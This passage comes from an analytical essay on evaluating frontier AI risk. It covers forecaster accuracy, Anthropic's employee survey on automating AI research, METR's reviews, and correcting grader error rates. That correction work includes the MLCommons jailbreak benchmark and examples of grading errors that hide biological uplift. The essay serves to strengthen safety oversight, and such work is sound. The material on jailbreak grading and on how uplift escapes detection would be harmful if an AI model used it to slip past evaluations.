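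Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial's estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chance of success. The median forecasts also imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which the trial can rule out because the data are compatible with a gain of at most about 7 points. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair if the effect is measured in percentage points.

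Hong and colleagues made the same mistake as the forecasters. They chose the size of the trial by assuming success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The intermediate results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 steps the researchers tracked. Anyone planning a similar trial should collect forecasts about these steps as well as the final outcome, because more participants reach the steps.

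The results may also understate what practised users could do. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), points out that 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images can help with troubleshooting. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during it.

Forecasts have been too high for laboratory work but too low for benchmarks. Parry and colleagues note that AI models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. It would be a mistake for evaluators to simply mark down experts' estimates of danger, because no single correction would fix both errors.

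### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For each forecast, the evaluator counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that number from the stated probability, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better.

Suppose an expert gives one protocol a 90 percent chance of working and another a 20 percent chance. If the first works and the second fails, the expert's score is

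((0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.025

If both fail, the score is ((0.9 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.425, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50 percent. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also gives experts a reason to report what they believe, since an expert who believes the chance is 30 percent expects the lowest score by saying 30 percent.

In the trial, for example, forecasting the median virologist's 40 percent chance for each of the 77 people in the AI group would have produced a Brier score of 0.170. The median superforecaster's 16 percent would have scored 0.061, and the best possible single forecast, 5.2 percent, would have scored 0.049.

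An expert is well calibrated if events they call 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated expert who says "30 percent" 20 times could easily see anywhere from two to ten of the events happen. A well-calibrated expert may still be unable to tell good protocols from bad ones. If half of all protocols work, someone who says "50 percent" about every one is perfectly calibrated.

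No scoring rule helps much with very rare events. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain abilities. The chance of at least one such epidemic in a century would be 26 percent at the lower rate and 78 percent at the higher one, so even a hundred years of records might not show which rate was right.

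An evaluator can still check whether an expert's estimates are consistent with one another. Gupta and colleagues asked experts how likely each stage of an attack plan was to succeed and how likely the whole plan was to deliver a weapon. If a plan has five necessary stages and an expert gives each an 80 percent chance, the whole plan can have at most an 80 percent chance, and only 33 percent if the stages are independent. Two separate panels, one technical and one operational, also estimated each plan's chance of delivery, so the gap between their estimates measures reproducibility.

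### Weighting experts by their record

When experts disagree, an evaluator can average their estimates or give more weight to experts who have been accurate before. The best-known method for weighting experts by accuracy is Roger Cooke's classical model. Experts first answer a set of questions, often about ten, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median estimate and a range they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. They then give the same kind of estimate for the question the evaluator wants answered.

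Each expert's weight depends on their calibration and on how narrow their stated ranges are. Calibration is measured by how plausible the expert's results would be if those ranges were right. Narrowness matters because a range from zero to a billion is nearly always correct but uninformative. Experts with poor enough calibration get no weight.

Suppose two experts each give 90 percent ranges for ten questions, and the first expert's ranges contain nine of the true answers while the second's contain only four. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts. If the first expert then gives a weapons plan a 10 percent chance of working and the second gives it 50 percent, a simple average is 30 percent. Cooke's method puts nearly all the weight on the first expert and gives a figure close to 10 percent.

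Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, warned that testing the weights on the questions that produced them makes the method look better than it is. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies, using most of the questions with known answers to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and narrowness. But the performance-weighted estimates were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones on those remaining questions, so the advantage came from narrower ranges. Evaluators who worry more about overconfidence than vagueness may reasonably prefer a plain average.

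Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters in their survey on 12 questions with known answers. The best 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists, so a panel chosen by job title would have looked very different. However, the questions all concerned one trial, and a single wrong belief about novices could have made most of a forecaster's answers wrong. Twelve questions about 12 different experiments would be a much better test. Relying on the best 15 would also have changed the final estimate only modestly. They put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group.

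### How Anthropic has asked its staff

To decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, Anthropic asked whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the computer-scored tests could no longer rule this out because the model did too well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees' opinions.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had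 been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, so METR considered it more accurate to say that 15 people had put the chance below 50 percent and one had not answered.

METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, questioning only the people who gave one answer misses the mistakes among those who gave the other. Suppose that 10 of 40 employees believe a model has crossed a threshold, 30 believe it has not, and a fifth of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The survey then records 14 votes for "crossed". If the company questions only those 14 people, it corrects six mistaken votes and reports eight, but it never finds the two people who ticked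 "not crossed" by mistake. Questioning everyone would give the correct total of ten. A company should follow up with everyone, or with a random sample from both sides, and publish the original answers next to the revised ones.

The answer options were a more serious problem. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 percent chance, they would all have answered "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option below 1 percent or letting people enter any percentage. It also objected to the wording, which could encourage low answers. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR already doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own trials with programmers.

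METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research, not on the survey. Anthropic reported internal survey results again when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview.

In the study of AI-enabled epidemics, by contrast, researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for numerical probabilities under stated conditions. The experts' median answers, 0.3 and 1.5 percent, would both have fallen into the lowest box on Anthropic's survey. However, outsiders may know less than employees about an unreleased model, and a median doesn't show how widely they disagree. In Parry and colleagues' survey, where the median outbreak risk was also 0.3 percent, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference.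 That range narrowed in a second survey, but by then the respondents had seen one another's forecasts.

Anthropic has since changed the threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a July 2026 version of the policy sets two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than, for example, more computing power. Unlike the earlier threshold, which was whether a model could do someone's job, this is one that data can help assess.

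The data still did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

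METR also spent 11 weeks investigating the speed-up, using performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR estimated a doubling on well-defined tasks, with the figure ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. For estimates like these, giving the probability that the true figure exceeds 2 would be more informative than a yes or no.

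Anthropic did not count Claude Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz rejected that decision, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, in its summary for the new model's system card, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. That judgment doesn't settle the dispute, because research could double in speed long before AI does all of it.

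### Giving several panels the same evidence

An evaluator can measure how much a verdict depends on the assessors by giving the same evidence to several panels. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot run this test on METR's investigation. To make the test possible, Anthropic would have to show the unredacted evidence to a second panel under the same confidentiality terms as METR.

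Suppose 15 assessors form three panels of five. Each person reads the file alone and records a probability that the model has crossed the threshold, with reasons. Each panel then meets and agrees on a figure. If the three panels settle on 20, 25 and 70 percent, and the policy requires stronger safeguards above 30 percent, the decision depends on which panel the developer asked. At least one panel should come from outside the company, because experts tend to favour whoever hires them. If each person spends two days on the file at $100 an hour, the exercise costs $24,000.

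The evaluator can also test whether assessors respond to evidence. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25 percent of the AI group succeeded while the internet group's success rate stayed at 5 percent. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. An evaluator could give panels files that differ only in one such result, clearly labelled as hypothetical. If the result bears directly on the threshold but the panels give the same probability, they are probably basing their verdict on something else.

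To check whether the panels are right, the evaluator needs files with known answers, and can build some of them from past models. For example, the evaluator could give an assessor the benchmark results available in mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 outscoring 94 percent of virologists on a troubleshooting test, along with the planning trial for Claude Opus 4. The assessor would then predict how novices would do in the laboratory.

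However, many experts already know how the case turned out, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The evaluator can remove names and dates, recruit people who have not followed the field closely, and ask afterwards whether anyone recognised the case. Hindsight may also lead the person who assembles the file to select the evidence that turned out to matter, so it is safer to use the complete file as it stood on the day of the original decision.

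Past models also provide few examples of extreme danger, so the evaluator should ask about lower thresholds that some models had crossed and others had not. Even then, the number of models limits how precisely the evaluator can estimate error rates. An assessor who correctly recognises all ten crossings in a set of files could still have a true miss rate of 26 percent.

Forecasts about the near future avoid the hindsight problem. Assessors can record probabilities now for results due within months, such as the next laboratory trial or the next outside estimate of research speed, and the evaluator can score them when the results arrive. Parry and colleagues' forecasters have already made such predictions. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate is 7 percent for any repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent for one in 2030.

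## Reporting error rates and correcting the evaluation's result

An evaluator who knows how often graders err can estimate what the evaluation would have found without their mistakes. Suppose graders label a model's answers as hazardous or safe. They flag most of the hazardous answers and, by mistake, some of the safe ones, so

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

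Rearranging this gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests. Lee and colleagues simulated an automated grader that passed 30 percent of wrong answers and failed 10 percent of right ones. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around its raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the interval around the corrected score did so about 95 percent of the time. However, the simulation kept the grader's error rates constant, and a real grader's error rates change.

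### When the grader is too poor to correct

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tests how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) produce hazardous responses. A group of AI models grades the responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models passed 16.4 percent of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones.

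Suppose a grader with these error rates flags 45 percent of a model's responses. The corrected rate is

(0.45 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.164 − 0.379) = 0.071 / 0.457 ≈ 16%

If it flags 40 percent, the corrected rate is about 5 percent, so a small change in the observed rate cuts the estimate by more than two-thirds. Dividing by 0.457 makes any mistake in the observed rate about 2.2 times as large, and it also magnifies mistakes in the error rates. If the 37.9 percent figure came from 400 safe responses, for example, its margin of error would be about 5 points, and the corrected rate could be from 6 to 23 percent.

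The error rates also cannot be right for the benchmark. A grader that flags 37.9 percent of safe responses and most hazardous ones must flag at least 37.9 percent of all responses. This one flagged 18.65 percent of responses to jailbreaks and 11.08 percent of responses to plain requests, so the correction formula gives negative rates of hazardous responses. The grader must have flagged a far smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark, which used 264 prompts and eight models, than in the validation test, which used 15 prompts and 12 models.

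Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the grader stable enough to compare each model with a reference model. However, the grader's errors can distort this comparison too. Suppose the reference model gives hazardous responses 5 percent of the time and another model does so 20 percent of the time. The second model's rate is four times the reference rate, which should earn it the benchmark's lowest grade, "Poor". At the error rates found in validation, the grader would flag 40 percent of the reference model's responses and 47 percent of the other's. The ratio would be 1.2, which earns a "Good".

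Improving the grader therefore helps more than correcting its results. If its false-positive and false-negative rates were both 5 percent, the formula would divide by 0.9 and barely magnify mistakes. Measuring a poor grader's error rates also takes a lot of expert time. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had AI models check one another's answers to questions with known answers. They then calculated whether calibrating the AI judge would take fewer human labels than estimating accuracy directly. It would in only 6 of 56 pairings on one benchmark and in none on another. By their formula, if the true hazard rate were 16 percent, calibrating a grader with MLCommons's error rates would take about eight times as many human labels as grading directly, even if automated grading were free and unlimited.

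A small correction does not prove that a grader is good. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier that missed 17.5 percent of flawed add-ons and flagged 5.8 percent of sound ones. Correcting for these errors raised the study's estimate of the share of add-ons with flaws only from 26.1 to 26.5 percent. The change was small mainly because the two kinds of error happen to cancel when about a quarter of the add-ons are flawed, although the paper attributes it to the low false positive rate. If the same classifier had flagged 10 percent of all the add-ons, the corrected figure would have been 5.5 percent.

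### How grading errors can hide uplift

Suppose a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards if a model at least doubles people's chance of producing a workable plan. The true success rate is 20 percent with the internet alone and 50 percent with the model, a 2.5-fold increase. Graders fail 10 percent of the workable plans and pass 10 percent of the unworkable ones. They would then report

internet group: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

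model group: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

The increase now looks 1.9-fold, and the model falls below the threshold. The graders treated both groups alike, but the internet group had more bad plans for them to pass by mistake. The difference between the groups also shrinks, from 30 points to 24, so a study would need about 70 percent more participants to have the same chance of detecting it. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the same shrinkage and warns that ignoring it makes a test too likely to rule out a difference above a threshold.

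The problem is worse when successes are rare. If the true rates were 4 and 10 percent, still a 2.5-fold increase, the graders would report 13 and 18 percent, only a 1.4-fold increase.

The formula recovers the true rates of 20 and 50 percent if the graders' error rates are accurate and the same for both groups. The error rates may differ between groups because a model's fluent prose can make a bad plan look good. Suppose the model gives no help and 20 percent of each group succeeds, but graders pass 20 percent of the bad plans written with the model and 10 percent of those written without it. They would report success rates of 34 percent with the model and 26 percent without it, a false 1.3-fold increase. An evaluator should therefore measure the graders' errors separately on plans written with and without a model.

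Bias can also hide a real benefit. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which an automated judge favours long answers and so finds no benefit from a feature that makes writing plainer and shorter. Correcting the result with a random sample of human labels reveals the benefit.

Before paying for any tests, the developer can calculate how large an error would change its decision. If graders err equally often in both directions, at a rate *e*, the true increase is exactly two-fold when

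(0.50 − *e*) / (0.26 − *e*) = 2

which gives *e* = 2 percent. A developer that reports a 1.9-fold increase and treats its model as below the threshold is therefore relying on graders who err less than 2 percent of the time. Showing this would take about 150 error-free judgments of workable plans and another 150 of unworkable ones. If the observed rates had been 40 and 50 percent, the graders would have to err 30 percent of the time to hide a two-fold increase, so the developer could reasonably spend its experts' time elsewhere.

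### Errors that automated graders inherit

Evaluators usually measure an automated grader's errors against human labels, which contain errors of their own. Suppose human labellers produced the faulty answer key in the earlier example, where 20 of 200 protocols were dangerous and the key mislabelled 10 percent of each kind. Against that key, a perfect grader appeared to miss 50 percent of dangerous protocols and flag 1.2 percent of harmless ones. If an evaluator used those rates to "correct" the perfect grader's result, the share of dangerous protocols would become

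(0.10 − 0.012) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.012) ≈ 18%

The grader's original figure of 10 percent was right, and the correction replaced it with the human labellers' wrong figure of 18 percent. If a black-box study has measured the labellers' error rates, the evaluator can apply the formula again with those rates, which gives (0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 10 percent. Lee and colleagues skip this second step because they treat human judgment as the truth.

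The MLCommons error rates of 16.4 and 37.9 percent mostly measure how often the automated grader disagreed with one reviewer. Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 responses, and their agreement score was 0.88 for whether a response broke the rules. One person then labelled the other 819 alone. MLCommons plans a larger set of labels, with a process for settling disagreements.

Comparing an automated grader with people who disagree among themselves shows even less. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and an AI judge labelled whether a model had abandoned its position under pressure. On 30 shared items, Cohen's kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge. The paper attributes the disagreement more to ambiguous cases than to the judge. That may be right, but the figures show only that the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed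 with each other, and don't measure anyone's accuracy.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical model, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, that helps evaluators learn more from such disagreements. The model treats the human expert as one more grader. It estimates how strict each grader is and whether any grader favours long answers or a particular AI model, with a margin of error for each estimate. An evaluator can then tell a consistent bias from random noise, but still needs cases with known answers to decide which grader is right.

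### What a developer should report

Courts need to know how far to trust a forensic examiner, and Texas has developed a scheme for this that AI developers could copy. In 1995 a jury convicted Nanon Williams of murder after a Houston firearms examiner testified that there was "no way in the world" that a bullet from the victim's body had come from another man's .22 calibre pistol. Later testing showed that the bullet had come from that pistol. A complaint about the case led to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint* (2024).

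The commission, which accredits the state's crime laboratories, adopted a distinction proposed by Henry Swofford and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Method performance* is how well a procedure distinguishes matching items from non-matching ones. *Method conformance* is whether the examiner followed that procedure in a given case, which is part of what PCAST called validity as applied.

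To report performance, the commission wants laboratories to publish a table of every kind of answer, because false positive and false negative rates alone can mislead. An examiner who calls every comparison inconclusive makes neither error, just like one who is always right. The commission also wants a table showing how often two examiners reach the same conclusion. In its example, from the FBI and Ames study, when one examiner had wrongly matched two bullets, a second examiner never repeated the mistake and answered "inconclusive" 95 percent of the time.

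The Texas Forensic Science Commission told examiners not to present error rates from published black-box studies as their accuracy in a particular case. Laboratories follow different rules, so each should use data from its own method, ideally on evidence of similar difficulty.

For the specimen study of 20 biologists, the first table might look like this:

| | Graders passed it | Graders said "unclear" | Graders failed it |
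|---|---|---|---|
| Sound protocols | 480 | 90 | 30 |
| Faulty protocols | 90 | 60 | 450 |

Readers can calculate the error rates from this under any rule for undecided answers. They also need to know how the study relates to the evaluation:

| Item | What the developer might disclose |
|---|---|
| Graders | The study tested all 20 staff biologists, and 17 of them graded this evaluation |
| Cases | An outside organisation chose 60 protocols at random from four models' outputs and planted a fault in a copy of each |
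| Undecided answers | "Unclear" earned no marks, in the study or in the evaluation |
| Missing answers | Graders left nothing blank |
| Uncertainty | Graders missed 15 percent of faults, with a plausible range of 7.5 to 22.5 percent |
| Dates | The study took place in March, and the evaluation in June used a newer model |
| Conformance | Graders did not know which model wrote each protocol, but three saw a colleague's score before giving their own |

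This would add error rates and conformance to the grader details that STREAM already asks for.

How the evaluator chose the validation cases affects whether the error rate applies to the main measurement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing them by the same method as the cases in the main measurement, since errors may be more or less common in a convenient sample than in the rest.

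A corrected result also needs a wider interval, because the error rates are estimates too. Let *p* be the observed rate among *n* answers and *t* the corrected rate. Let *a* be the false positive rate, measured on *m*₀ cases where the right answer is "no", and *b* the false negative rate, measured on *m*₁ cases where it is "yes". Leaving out the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues make, the 95 percent margin of error is

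1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *t*²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If the internet group in the uplift example had 100 people, and each error rate came from 100 cases, the corrected success rate would be 20 percent, give or take 12 points, compared with an uncorrected rate of 26 percent, give or take 9. The formula assumes independent judgments, so the real margin would probably be wider.

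Good reporting can be brief, as a study of AI-written peer reviews shows. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. It reports that the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its intervals account for both differences between papers and uncertainty in the error rates, and it states the assumption that those rates stayed constant across all 65,704 pairs.

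### Cost, scarce experts and outdated error rates

Cost has slowed this kind of testing in forensic science. In 2016 PCAST hoped that blind proficiency tests would be widely used within five years, at least in large laboratories. By 2024 two Texas laboratories had programmes and two more were preparing them, and the commission blamed a lack of resources, not of desire. The cost is easier to justify for a large AI evaluation. Grading for the specimen study would cost $70,000, less than 4 percent of the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial, although preparing the cases would add to that.

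Experts' time may be scarcer than money. The specimen study takes 35 hours from each of 20 biologists, who could otherwise be grading. Developers can avoid wasting those hours on judgments that hardly affect the decision if they first calculate how large an error would change it. They could also share test cases and pool the results. The Texas commission wants the state's 23 accredited firearms laboratories to share validation data for the same reason, but notes that this works only if their written procedures are specific enough for everyone to follow the same method. Developers would similarly need a common rubric and common rules for answering "unclear".

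The strongest objection is that error rates go out of date as models and tasks change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly unsuitable error rates can distort a result. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. An AI judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, partly because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which included the true difference but was too wide to show which model was better.

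Fiedler advises weakening the claim when a judge is poor or inconsistent, instead of looking for a more favourable formula. The same advice suits an old error rate for human graders. The developer can use the old rate to widen the range of plausible results, since it can still show roughly how wrong a result might be, but using it to move the estimate itself is much riskier.

A quick recheck can reveal a large change in the error rate but may miss a moderate one. Suppose graders used to err 10 percent of the time, and the evaluator tests them on 50 answers from a new model. If the evaluator concludes that the error rate has risen whenever graders make ten or more errors, it would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time when the rate hasn't changed. But if the rate had doubled to 20 percent, the evaluator would detect the increase only 56 percent of the time. A developer whose model is near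 a danger threshold should therefore test graders on more than 50 answers.

### Who could run or require the tests

Shared tests need someone to keep the cases secret and score the answers. MLCommons already withholds its jailbreak prompts from the public and reserves its detailed evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, so it could hold a set of tests for graders under similar restrictions. A government AI institute could hold tests with material too dangerous for a consortium. The outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI could give both companies' graders the same cases, which would show whether one company's graders are stricter.

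Independent evaluators also exercise judgment, and their independence does not guarantee accuracy. They could take the same tests as the developers' graders. Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. An auditor there could check whether a developer has measured its graders' errors, and could publish its own staff's test results.

A regulator can start as the Texas Forensic Science Commission did when it decided to make a blind-checking policy a condition of accreditation for firearms laboratories. Each policy must set a minimum number of cases in which a second examiner works without knowing the first one's conclusion, and cover exclusions or inconclusive answers as well as matches. The commission left the details to the laboratories, subject to review by a task group.

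An AI regulator could likewise require developers to publish a full table of their graders' decisions without setting a maximum error rate. A maximum would give developers a reason to choose easy test cases, as commercial pressure has done in forensic proficiency testing.
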